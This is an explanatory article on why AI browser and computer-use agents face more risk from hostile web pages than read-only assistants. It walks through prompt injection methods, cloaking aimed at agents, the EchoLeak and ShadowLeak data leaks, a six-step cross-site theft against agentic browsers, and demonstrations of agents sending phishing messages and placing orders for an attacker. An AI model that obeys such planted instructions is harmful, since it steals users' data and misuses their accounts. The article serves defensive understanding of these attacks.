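# Why AI agents that click and execute are more exposed on the web than systems that only read

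## What is an agent that clicks and executes, and how does it differ from a system that only reads?

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model receives a description of its surroundings and picks an action, a program carries out the action, and the model receives the result and picks again. A browser agent opens pages, clicks and types in a web browser. A computer-use agent operates a whole computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard, and sometimes a command line, so it can also run programs and change files. A system that only reads takes in outside text, such as a web page or an email, and returns an answer, but it cannot act on websites, files or accounts.

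The same model can serve as an agent or as a system that only reads. In both roles it reads text that strangers wrote and can change, but only the agent can then click or execute commands.

### Ordering a kettle

Suppose a user asks an agent to find and order a well-reviewed electric kettle for under $40. In auto browse, the browser agent built into Google's Chrome, the user types the request and Gemini, Google's AI model, replies with a plan. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user should check this plan before clicking the button that starts the task. Gemini then chooses which sites to visit and may share the user's personal information with them.

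From there the loop runs by itself. The agent opens a shop and receives a view of the front page. The model finds the search box and outputs an instruction to type "electric kettle" into it. The browser enters the words, the page changes, and the agent receives a new view, a list of forty kettles. The model opens one with a high rating, reads the reviews, goes back, opens another, and eventually clicks "Add to basket". After perhaps twenty turns it reaches the checkout. Auto browse is designed to hand over to the user here, who has to press the buy button, 9to5Google (2026) reported. Google still lists completing a purchase without permission among the mistakes that Gemini might make.

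The Microsoft study *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) divides each of an agent's turns into five steps. The agent captures a view of the page, combines it with the task and its record of earlier steps, reasons about what to do, issues a command, and observes the effect, which becomes the starting point of the next turn.

An agent usually receives the page as a screenshot or a text summary, and some agents use both. Software makes the summary by shortening the browser's internal outline of the page (the document object model, or DOM) and numbering every button and link. The kettle's page might yield a line such as "14, button, Add to basket". A screenshot preserves layout and pictures, but the model has to work out from the pixels where each button is. A summary identifies the buttons exactly but loses most of the layout.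 It can also include text that the page's author has hidden from human visitors, for instance by setting it in white on a white background.

The model outputs text, and a program around it, which Jones and colleagues call the orchestrator, turns that text into an action. If the model outputs "click 14", the program looks up element 14 and clicks it. If the model is working from a screenshot, it outputs a pair of coordinates, and the program moves a virtual pointer there and clicks. In auto browse, the model runs in Google's cloud, while the scrolling, clicking and typing happen on the user's own device. The shop receives what looks like a click from a normal customer, and Jones and colleagues point out that websites can't reliably tell an agent's actions from its user's. An agent with a command line works the same way. The model writes a command, the program runs it, and the model receives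 the output as its next observation.

Chrome also has a system that only reads, Gemini's side panel. *Google steers Chrome users to Gemini for product details and reviews* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the panel can draw on up to ten open tabs, including product pages, and summarize a shop's reviews. The user opens the tabs, asks a question, gets a paragraph back and does the rest alone. If a seller has filled the page with fake praise, the paragraph may recommend a bad kettle, but the user still has to visit the shop, look at the price and decide to pay, and may notice something wrong on the way. An agent misled by the same reviews puts the kettle in the basket. Worse outcomes are possible because the agent can also type into forms and open other sites.

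### Prompt injection

Fake reviews can fool people as easily as models, but prompt injection specifically targets the model. An attacker places content where a model will read it, so that the model treats it as something other than untrusted data, typically as an instruction. A kettle review might begin by saying how fast the water boils, then tell any AI assistant reading it to do something the user never requested. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker has no access to the conversation and reaches the model through outside content. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the system's own input.

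The content can be something other than a review, and it can be hidden from the user. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives the example of a user who asks Claude, the company's AI model, to draft replies to some emails. One email could contain a hidden instruction to forward the others to the attacker.

A model can follow instructions in a web page, such as a kettle review, because the page's text reaches it in the same sequence as the user's request. A language model receives one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. That sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the web page. When Claude reads a page in Chrome, for example, it issues a "tool call", and the page's text is added to the sequence as a "tool result". Developers can label the parts and train the model to give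 the user's part more weight than a page's. But the labels are also input to the same prediction, and no separate mechanism stops a sentence in the page from influencing the model's next action as a sentence from the user would.

In SQL injection, an older attack, an attacker types a command in SQL, the language used to control databases, into a search field, for example, and a carelessly built website runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database can never execute it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, who directs platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that current language models have no equivalent because they don't distinguish between data and instructions. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy".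 In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone without privileges has tricked into using its own privileges for them.

This argument does not establish how often injections succeed. A well-trained model may ignore nearly all of them, but its developers cannot prove that it will ignore the next one. This is why David C expects that prompt injection may never get the complete fix that SQL injection has.

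### What browsers already do about hostile pages

Browser makers have been dealing with untrustworthy pages since the 1990s, and one of their main defences is the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain and port in a web address, so a bank and a kettle shop have different origins, and so do the http and https versions of a single site. Suppose a user has signed in to a bank in one tab and opens an unfamiliar shop in another. If a script on the shop's page, a small program that the browser runs automatically, tries to read the account balance from the bank's page, the browser refuses because the origins do not match. Without such a rule, as Google's developer site web.dev explains, one compromised script could expose everything in the user's browser. The protection is limited, however. Broadly, according to W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, a reference page from the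 web's main standards body, one origin may send information to another but may not receive information from it. A ban on sending would have ruled out links between websites. The policy also governs only what pages and their scripts do, so it does not restrict an agent that can read both the shop's tab and the bank's tab, just as it does not restrict the user.

### Three factors in exposure

An agent's exposure to hostile pages depends on how likely it is to encounter hostile content, how likely that content is to mislead it, and how much harm follows if it does. In the simplest model, the expected harm from a task is the product of these three factors.

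How often attacks reach an agent should be measured separately from the share of those attacks that succeed, because the two can move in opposite directions. In some of Anthropic's test runs, Claude never came across the malicious instructions because of the route it happened to take through the task. Fewer attacks reached Claude Opus 4.5 than reached the newer models in the comparison, but a larger share of those attacks succeeded. Counting only successful attacks per task would give the older model credit for its choice of route.

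An agent that acts is plausibly more likely to encounter a prompt injection, since it opens pages that its user never picked. Only measurement can settle whether acting also makes the same model easier to mislead. The clearest effect of acting is on how much harm an injection can do. David C writes that when a model can use tools, the impact of an injection grows to the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. For a browser agent, much of that depends on which accounts are signed in. Google states that auto browse can access the same sites as the user, including those where the user is already signed in. Gemini Spark, a Google agent that can use auto browse, sometimes works in a separate remote browser instead, where the task stops at a sign-in page until the user takes over. The same injection on the same page could therefore do much more harm in a browser with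 signed-in accounts than in one without them.

### Counting attacks

Researchers usually measure the second factor with an attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Interpreting this rate requires knowing what counts as a case. A per-attempt rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. A per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, where each scenario has its own user task, web page and attacker's goal.

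Say a team tries ten attacks in each of ten scenarios, and five of the hundred attacks succeed. The per-attempt rate is 5%. The per-scenario rate is 50% if the successes fall in five different scenarios, and 10% if they all fall in the same one. Each figure is correct, but a reader who saw only one could think the agent was fairly safe or quite unsafe.

Repetition matters outside the laboratory too. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1-p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1-p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

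1-(1-p)^n

If p is 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in a hundred, and 95% in three hundred. n is the number of attacks the agent encounters, and most tasks will involve none. But Google allows AI Ultra subscribers up to 200 auto browse requests a day, and an attacker who plants an attack in one review can reach every agent that reads it.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. Ten copies of one attack on the same model tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the true chance of a breach lower than the formula predicts. The chance is higher than predicted if the attacker studies each failure and revises the attack.

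### Which products act in this way

As of December 2026, the large AI companies sell these agents to ordinary consumers. On December 3, Google announced that auto browse, until then available only with its AI Pro and Ultra subscriptions, was coming to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*). Anthropic opened Claude in Chrome to every paid plan in August. Claude in Chrome works with the user's existing logins and no longer needs approval for every action, because a second program checks each one first.

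OpenAI's agents are now mostly in the ChatGPT desktop application. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser inside the application that keeps its own logins, an extension that works in the user's existing Chrome profile, and a cloud browser that continues tasks in the background. It also advises users to treat website content as untrusted. 9to5Mac reported that the application also has a computer-use feature.

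Several security studies tested ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent that OpenAI released in October 2025 and has since withdrawn. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it was merging Atlas, ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex into one desktop application (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*). OpenAI's notice to users, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, set August 9 as the day Atlas would stop working. Results for Atlas apply to its successor only as far as the two share a model and safeguards.

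## In what sense is the web an adversary and not a passive source of text?

Suppose a company asks a language model to summarize its employee handbook. The company knows who wrote it, the authors weren't thinking about language models, and every reader gets the same words. If the model misreads a paragraph, nobody intended it to. An agent shopping online for a kettle has none of these assurances. Strangers wrote part of what it reads, the shop's server can send it text that people never see, and pages can change in response to its clicks. Some of the text may come from an attacker who has studied the agent's defences.

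Anthropic calls the web "an adversarial environment". It is adversarial in the sense that anyone can put hostile content where an agent will read it, and the agent's developer can't know in advance which content is hostile. The web as a whole has no aims, and most people who write on it give no thought to AI agents, but the developer still has to prepare for the worst page the agent might open as well as the typical one. A single document can also be hostile, such as a CV with a hidden instruction to an automated screener, but a person chose to hand that document over, and it doesn't change while the model reads it.

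### Strangers' text on honest sites

Even an honest shop's page has several authors. The shop sets the price, customers write the reviews and advertisers fill the banners. The same-origin policy does not help an agent tell a customer's words from the shop's, because both have the same origin.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tests web agents on copies of six services (Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork). It uses these services because they let users write in many places, such as reviews, comments, posts and profiles. In one example, the attack is in the location field of a calendar event, and the agent reads it when the user asks for the event's details. The tests use only text because attackers on real platforms typically control only what users can edit.

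These sites are copies, and researchers planted the attacks in them. On the live web, strangers plant a smaller share of injections than the argument might suggest. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion archived web addresses and confirmed 12,075 injections. The sites' own operators had planted about 81% of them. Another 17.6% came from outside contributors, for example in job postings, and 1.8% came from comments and similar posts. The outsiders' share is larger when counted by site, because an operator can repeat one line across thousands of pages. On 106 of the 285 affected sites, the injection came from someone other than the operator.

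### Pages that only agents see

A site can also send different content to different visitors, which is called cloaking. Spammers have long used it to show search engines one page and people another. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, point out that someone who clicked on a search result at least saw the page the spammer had prepared for people. When an agent reads the page, its user sees only the agent's answer, and a user who opens the same address to check may find nothing wrong.

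To cloak a page, the operator first has to recognize the agent. Some agents identify themselves in the User-Agent string, a line of text that tells a website which browser or other program is visiting. Others can be recognized by traces of the software that automates them, by a data centre's network address, or by their behaviour. In *FP-Agent*, Wang (2026) recorded seven browsing agents and a group of people as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum on a specially built site. Differences in typing, scrolling and mouse movement separated the agents from the people and from one another. A detector based on these measurements caught all seven agents, whereas the commercial bot detection of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, caught one. This qualifies Jones and colleagues' point that websites can't reliably tell an agent's actions from its user's, because an operator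 who studies agents closely can do much better than common detection tools, which may fail.

Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, demonstrated what an attacker could do after recognizing an agent. The test site showed people software documentation but showed agents a page that asked them to prove their identity with a secret key stored on the user's machine. The attack succeeded against Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, whether it ran on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The test covered only one site and one agent product, with models from 2025, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it would work against current products.

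Chen and colleagues measured how common such different treatment is. They loaded pages from the 10,000 most popular sites under two User-Agent strings and kept everything else the same. One string was the Chrome browser's and the other was ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's software uses when it fetches pages for people using ChatGPT. Because many pages change between visits, the researchers loaded each page several times as Chrome and counted only differences larger than this normal variation. With the ChatGPT-User string, 74% of sites returned the same page, 5% returned an altered page and 21% refused the request. With Firefox's string, only 0.5% of sites refused.

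Many sites already treat visitors differently based on the name a visitor gives, but mostly to keep agents out. Chen and colleagues found that text written only for agents is rare. They also cite reports from 2026 of sponsored copy, a defamatory biography and decoy pages that sites served only to AI systems, so the practice exists outside the laboratory. However, their measurement would miss some of the worst cases, because an agent that works in an ordinary browser need not identify itself, and an attacker who wanted to detect it would look at its behaviour.

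### Pages that respond to the agent

The author of a saved page gets one chance to influence a model that summarizes it, while a site's operator gets up to twenty chances to influence an agent that takes twenty turns there. The operator also learns something about the agent from each click or form entry. In Zychlinski's demonstration, the server withheld the documentation until the agent had handed over the key, then supplied it. The user would have received the expected answer and had little reason to suspect a theft.

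Site operators already use a simple version of this exchange for defence. The injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected include 2,499 that test whether a visitor is an AI, typically by telling any AI to include a particular word in its response. A visitor that includes the word in a sign-up form or forum post reveals that it is an AI. The operators seem mainly to want to detect bots, but an attacker could use the same answer to decide what to send next.

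A page can exploit the agent's actions in other ways. A script can change the page after the agent looks at it but before the agent clicks. An attacker can also spread an instruction over several pages along the agent's route, as *WebTrap* (2026) demonstrates.

### One text for many agents

Scale also favours the attacker. As Zychlinski notes, someone can set up a single malicious site and wait for agents to arrive. If N agents read a planted text and obey it with average probability p, the expected number of successes is N × p. With 10,000 agents and a success rate of 0.1%, that is ten. The expected number is the same even though agents that run the same model tend to resist or fail together.

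Leaving injected text on a page takes almost no effort. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive, and 65.8% of the copies from a year earlier already contained an injection.

### Choosing the attack after the defence

An attacker can study an agent and write text that exploits its weaknesses, while ordinary authors write without thinking about them. If f(x) is the probability that a text x misleads the agent, the failure rate on ordinary pages is the average of f(x) over the texts people write, but the failure rate under attack is the largest f(x) the attacker can find. A filter that stops 99 of 100 known attacks has an average failure rate of 1% on them, but an attacker who discovers the hundredth can use it every time. For this reason, the programmer Simon Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless"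 in security.

A filter that attackers can beat still has some value if it makes the search for a working attack slow or expensive. But the attacker can search in private. Companies sell browser agents to anyone, so an attacker can subscribe, set up a web page and try different wordings until one works. Some developers imitate this in their own tests with attackers that adapt to the agent. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) describes a scam advertisement found by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, and its author had apparently prepared for several possible defences at once. Some attempts were invisible, some encoded and some in other languages, so a filter would have to catch every one.

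Developers can respond in turn, so a text planted a year ago has to work on today's models. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that the injections they found had a modest effect partly because most were fixed strings. But Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection isn't the kind of technical problem you solve and move on from.

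### Places to attack and actions to exploit

Anthropic gives two reasons why browsers are especially hard to protect from prompt injection. First, attacks can sit in very many places, since every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script that loads while the agent is browsing could carry one. Second, the agent can take many actions that an attacker could exploit, such as opening addresses, filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files.

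The first reason is about how often attacks reach a system, so it applies equally to systems that search the web and only summarize what they find. The second is about the harm those attacks cause, and it applies mainly to agents.

*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines a trap as content designed to misdirect or exploit an agent that interacts with it. The paper sorts traps into six classes by the part of the system they target.

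| Class of trap | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | What the agent perceives | An instruction in a part of the page's code that browsers do not display |
| Semantic manipulation | Its reasoning | A product page full of confident praise, with no instruction at all |
| Cognitive state | Its memory and learning | False statements in a source that the agent later retrieves as fact |
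| Behavioural control | Its actions | An instruction to find private data and send it to the attacker |
| Systemic | Many agents together | A signal that sends similar agents after the same limited resource |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising | A misleading summary that leads the user to approve a harmful step |

The classes overlap, and Franklin stressed that an attacker can combine them, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI*. For example, hidden text could deliver a behavioural control trap, and a misleading summary could then conceal the result. Semantic manipulation is especially hard to defend against because a filter that looks for commands will find none in a page of slanted praise, and honest marketing can look much the same.

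The classification lists possible attacks, and the evidence is stronger for some classes than for others. Franklin and colleagues describe some forms of content injection and behavioural control as better understood, and the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as more theoretical. Much of the evidence they cite comes from experiments. In one, Verma and Yadav inserted instructions into the code of 280 static web pages. The instructions altered summaries in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the model.

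### Injections on real sites

Several groups have looked for injections planted by people outside research teams. In April 2026, Google published a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion pages a month. Google first looked for typical phrases, such as those telling a model to ignore its instructions. It then used Gemini to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged naturally to its page, and people reviewed the results. The last two steps were essential because most of the first matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

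Many of the real injections were pranks, such as an invisible request that AI assistants change their tone. Others were meant to add useful context to AI summaries, get a business recommended, or keep AI systems away. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete the files on a user's machine. It judged these unsophisticated and saw no significant number of the advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025. Google didn't say how many injections it found, so its survey can't show how common they are.

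Unit 42 drew on its own monitoring data and described twelve cases in detail. One page tried to make an agent buy running shoes, another to make it send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and a third to subscribe the user to a paid plan. Across all the data, the most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 does not give the sample size, so the number of pages behind these percentages is unknown. It also sells protection against these attacks, and its statement that attackers are "actively" using them refers to attempts. It knew of no confirmed case in which the scam advertisement fooled an AI ad checker in actual use.

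The firmest numbers come from Khodayari and colleagues, who processed about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, covering 24.8 million hosts (roughly equivalent to sites). They searched for 3,963 suspicious phrases and found 27,860 matches. They then grouped similar matches, inspected them by hand, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. To study a wider range of cases, they added injections from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387.

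In this larger collection, 8,894 injections tried to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them output nonsense such as random numbers. Another 4,093 tried to protect personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 tried to detect bots. There were 1,521 that promoted a product, source or person. Only 157 contained destructive commands or similar text, and 13 tried to extract secrets or a system's confidential instructions. (One injection could count under several aims.)

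About half of the 15,387 injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page. A browser agent that works from a screenshot or a page summary would normally never receive them. In Unit 42's data, visible text was the most common way of delivering an injection, at 37.8%, whereas Khodayari and colleagues classed about 87% of theirs as invisible to people. The gap suggests that how researchers collect injections strongly affects what they find, and that neither set of percentages describes the web in general.

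To test whether the injections work, the same researchers asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 different injections, with each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text, and in 1.1% when the page kept its structure as HTML code or a browser snapshot. Small models reading plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs. Commercial models whose weights are not public followed it in only 5 of their 800 runs. In six runs, a model recognized the injection and obeyed it anyway. These rates are well below the 15% to 29% that Franklin and colleagues cite for instructions written by researchers, although the tests used different models and pages. None of the runs involved an agent that could click.

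None of the three surveys identifies anyone who lost money or data. This is weak evidence that no one did, because the researchers examined web pages and could not observe the agents that visited them.

### If nearly all pages are harmless

The pages described here are a tiny part of the web. The 9,676 affected pages make up about 8 in every million that Khodayari and colleagues searched. An agent that opened twenty random pages for each task would meet an injection in about one task in 6,000, and many of those injections would only be requests for something like random numbers. Attempts to extract secrets appeared on ten pages across the study's three sources, which is at most one in 120 million of the pages in the archive.

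The true figures are certainly higher, because the search would have missed unusual wordings, many texts in other languages, instructions inside images, and pages that show injections only to agents. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and pages that require a login. But even if the search found only one injection in a hundred, fewer than one page in a thousand would contain one.

Agents don't open pages at random, so their risk depends on which sites their tasks take them to. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites, and relatively low rates for banking and air travel. Shopping and job listings had higher rates than other topics even among popular sites, so an agent comparing kettles is likely to face more risk than one booking a flight.

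The share of hostile pages can also change, because it depends on what attackers expect to gain. Google repeated its search on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication, because agents are becoming more capable and attackers can automate more of their work. If that pace continued, malicious injections would roughly triple in a year but still be very rare.

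The objection that most web pages are harmless is weakest for someone an attacker has singled out. If an attacker knows that a company's accountant uses an agent to handle email, the attacker can send the accountant a malicious message, and then another if the first one fails.

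## What can a hostile page gain when the system reading it can also act?

Suppose the attacker's message to the accountant tells any AI that reads it to find the company's bank details and send them to an outside address. The result of that same message depends on what the program reading it can do. *Agentic Browser Security*, a post by Chaikin and Sahib for the browser maker Brave, contrasts asking an assistant to summarize a page about London flights with telling it to book a flight.

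David C argues that an injection can do as much harm as the model's tools allow. If he is right, giving the model another tool can make the worst possible outcome worse but can't make it less bad. Even a system that only reads can cause its user a loss, though.

### What a reading-only system can lose

The least harmful result is a false answer. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the security company Trail of Bits describes planting text in a PDF and on a public page of GitHub, a site for sharing code. Browser assistants that read the text claimed that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. The text also included a harmless description for the assistant to show anyone who asked for a summary, so asking for one would not have exposed the trick. A false answer does damage only if someone relies on it, but an accountant who asks for a summary of an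 invoice and gets the attacker's account number may well send the payment there.

A system that only reads can also leak private data. The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails, files and chats to answer questions. Copilot could not send email, but the software that displayed its answers loaded images automatically, which was enough to leak data (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*).

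The attacker first emailed an employee. Microsoft had a filter to catch prompt injections, but this email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI. Later the employee asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Following the email's instructions, Copilot took the most sensitive information in its context (all the text the model had received) and added it to the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's software tried to load the image, it sent the information to the attacker's server. The employee didn't have to click anything, or even open the email.

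Two more safeguards should have prevented this. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, and a browser rule allowed images only from approved addresses. The researchers got past the first by writing the link in a format that Copilot's filter didn't recognize, and past the second by routing the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. In their own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), they say they wrote a long email with sections on many office topics, such as leave of absence, so that questions on any of them could lead Copilot to retrieve it.

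The security company Aim Security discovered EchoLeak and reported it in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, before the details became public in June, and knew of no attacks on customers. On the standard ten-point severity scale, the flaw scored 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 in the US government's vulnerability database, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Even 7.5 counts as high, so a system that can't click or type can still pose a serious risk.

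Willison argues that a system is open to this kind of theft whenever it combines private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three. So did ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that browses the web to write reports, when a user connected it to Gmail. In a 2025 attack called ShadowLeak, an attacker hid an instruction in an email for Deep Research to find private data in the inbox and open a web address containing that data. Deep Research could open addresses itself, so the attack didn't need an image. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring the user's computer might never see it.

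The difference between reading and acting is therefore one of degree, but it is large. EchoLeak could expose only what was already in Copilot's context, whereas a browser agent can fetch more from any site where the user is signed in. The researchers had to defeat two safeguards to get the data out of Copilot, while an agent that opens pages and submits forms can send data out as part of its ordinary work. An agent can also send messages, place orders and change passwords, whereas a system that only reads can change very little. Microsoft's rating, reproduced in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), puts EchoLeak's effect on confidentiality at high, on integrity (whether data stays unaltered) at low, and on availability at none.

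However, a system that can act isn't always riskier than one that only reads. An assistant that can read all of a company's email puts more at risk than an agent comparing kettles in a fresh browser with no logins.

### A deputy with the user's logins

In Ravia's account of EchoLeak, Copilot is in effect the confused deputy that David C describes. A browser agent is a particularly powerful deputy because it often holds the user's logins.

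When someone signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request. The site treats any request with that cookie as the user's. Trail of Bits found that agentic browsers (browsers with a built-in AI agent) automatically reuse these cookies for the agent's requests. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that its agent acts inside the user's browser "just as you would", and that the agent becomes a higher-value target as it becomes more useful.

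Cross-site request forgery is an older, simpler version of this problem. A hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, such as an order to transfer money from a bank. The browser attaches the bank's cookie, so the order looks genuine. Banks can prevent this by putting a secret value in their own transfer form and rejecting any order without it. The browser's same-origin policy stops the hostile page from reading the secret. But an agent following the hostile page's instructions can open the bank's real page and submit the real form, secret included. This defeats the defence, which only checks that the order came from the bank's own page.

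A person with the same logins can also be tricked. David Kohlbrenner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, says attacks on agents are to some extent the same as attacks on people but tailored for machines, and that agents still fall for some that people wouldn't. Hidden text is one example, and fake page elements can also redirect an agent's clicks.

### Seven browsers and the same-origin policy

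In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined what a hostile page could do once it had misled the agent. In late January and early February 2026, they tested seven browsers with AI assistants, including ChatGPT Atlas with and without its agent mode.

The researchers built a page about a fictional Alice who likes cats. Inside it they placed an iframe, a frame that displays another web page, from a different domain. On the second page, they wrote that Alice likes horses. They then asked each assistant which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the assistant had read across origins, which the same-origin policy would have prevented the outer page's scripts from doing. Similar pages tested whether the assistant could read other tabs, hidden text and passwords, and whether it could type into a form. The researchers counted an ability as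 present if the assistant showed it at least once, and they tried at least three times, in fresh chats, before recording a failure.

| Browser | Reads a frame from another site | Types into a page when the user asks | Reads a password shown as dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Atlas, agent mode off | No | Only after permission to turn agent mode on | No |
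| Atlas, agent mode on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, with auto browse | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |

The four that could read another site's frame could also type, and together these two abilities make data theft possible. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe an attack in six steps:

1. The user visits the attacker's page.
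2. That page loads a page from another site, such as a bank, in a frame.
3. The user asks the agent to summarize the page.
4. The agent reads both the page and the frame, and follows an injected instruction to include the frame's contents in its summary.
5. The agent types the summary into a form on the attacker's page, as the injection also told it to do.
6. The form submits itself, and the attacker receives the contents.

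The same-origin policy doesn't stop this theft, because the agent copies the bank's data and no script has to.

The second step works only if the bank's page allows other sites to frame it and the bank's cookie rules let the user's login work inside the frame. Otherwise the frame stays empty or shows only a public page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner acknowledge that, for these reasons, frames on the modern web generally contain no secrets. This makes this version of the attack much less useful against a carefully built bank site.

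The attack also works in the other direction, which is more worrying. A malicious ad inside an email site could instruct the agent to copy the user's emails into a form in the ad. This only requires the email site to show a frame that the attacker controls, even if the site doesn't let others frame it. The researchers carried out both versions on Atlas in agent mode, using harmless text on their own test sites.

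The researchers found the preconditions for the same theft in Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Comet, but did not find an injection that worked on them. When they told each agent to do whatever a page instructed, Atlas in agent mode typed the requested words into the page, while the other three refused. The refusals came from the models, not a barrier in the browser, so the protection between sites in such a browser is only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection.

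Chrome allows an unusually direct comparison because Google added auto browse during the tests. Before the update in late January, Gemini could read a frame from another site but could not type into the page around it. Afterwards it could do both, and Chrome met the preconditions that some other browsers already met. The update would have given a hostile page written in December a possible way to get data out, even if the page had not changed.

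### Forged actions and false memories

An agent that can type can also act on one site for the benefit of another. For example, instructions injected into one page could tell the agent to fill in and submit a form on another site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner call this cross-origin action forgery, and found its preconditions in the same four browsers.

Such an attack was more dangerous with Claude in Chrome because Claude could insert JavaScript, the language of web scripts, into any page, including another site's frame. In the researchers' demonstration, an instruction in an embedded frame led Claude to alter the surrounding page, but only after Claude asked the user for confirmation and received it. Claude could do this because it is an extension with access to every site, whereas browser makers built the other assistants into their own browsers.

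A third attack uses the assistant's memory and needs neither an injection nor an action. Atlas, Gemini and Comet could draw on earlier chats when answering in a new tab. A fake bank site could supply a false phone number, and the assistant might repeat it days later without tracing it to that site. This affects systems that only read as much as those that act. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that data from different sites also mixes without an attacker.

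### Fewer powers, stronger protection

Firefox AI Mode was the least risky browser in the study and also the most limited. Its assistant received a page's text only when the user pressed a summary button, and that text did not include any frames. Brave and Edge also combined limited abilities with stronger protection.

This pattern is partly true by definition, since typing into a page is both a useful ability and a step in the attack. One exception is Copilot in Edge, which was the only assistant that freely read tabs from different sites without asking, although it couldn't type into any of them. The tests couldn't always show whether an assistant was unable to do something or had declined to do it. The difference matters because a cleverer injection might change a model's response but could not add a missing ability. Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the research through gifts.

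The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. The researchers' public question-and-answer page only advises caution, particularly with Claude in Chrome because it can insert scripts.

### The vendors' responses

Roesner and Kohlbrenner informed every vendor more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers called thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full prompt injection attack. Perplexity later declined it too, according to the University of Washington, and Anthropic and Firefox did not reply.

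OpenAI's objection is valid but limited. The attack on Atlas used a simplified injection, and in the basic test the user had told the agent to obey the page, so neither result shows how often Atlas would follow hostile text during an ordinary task. But the study mainly claims that if an injection succeeds, the same-origin policy no longer protects the user's data on other sites. A low success rate would make such thefts less frequent but wouldn't reduce the harm from each one.

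SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes attacks on Atlas demonstrated by researchers at Zenity, a company that sells AI security. In one, the user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A comment below the post diverted the agent to WhatsApp, where it sent phishing messages to all of the user's contacts. In another, Atlas placed an Amazon order for delivery to the attacker's address.

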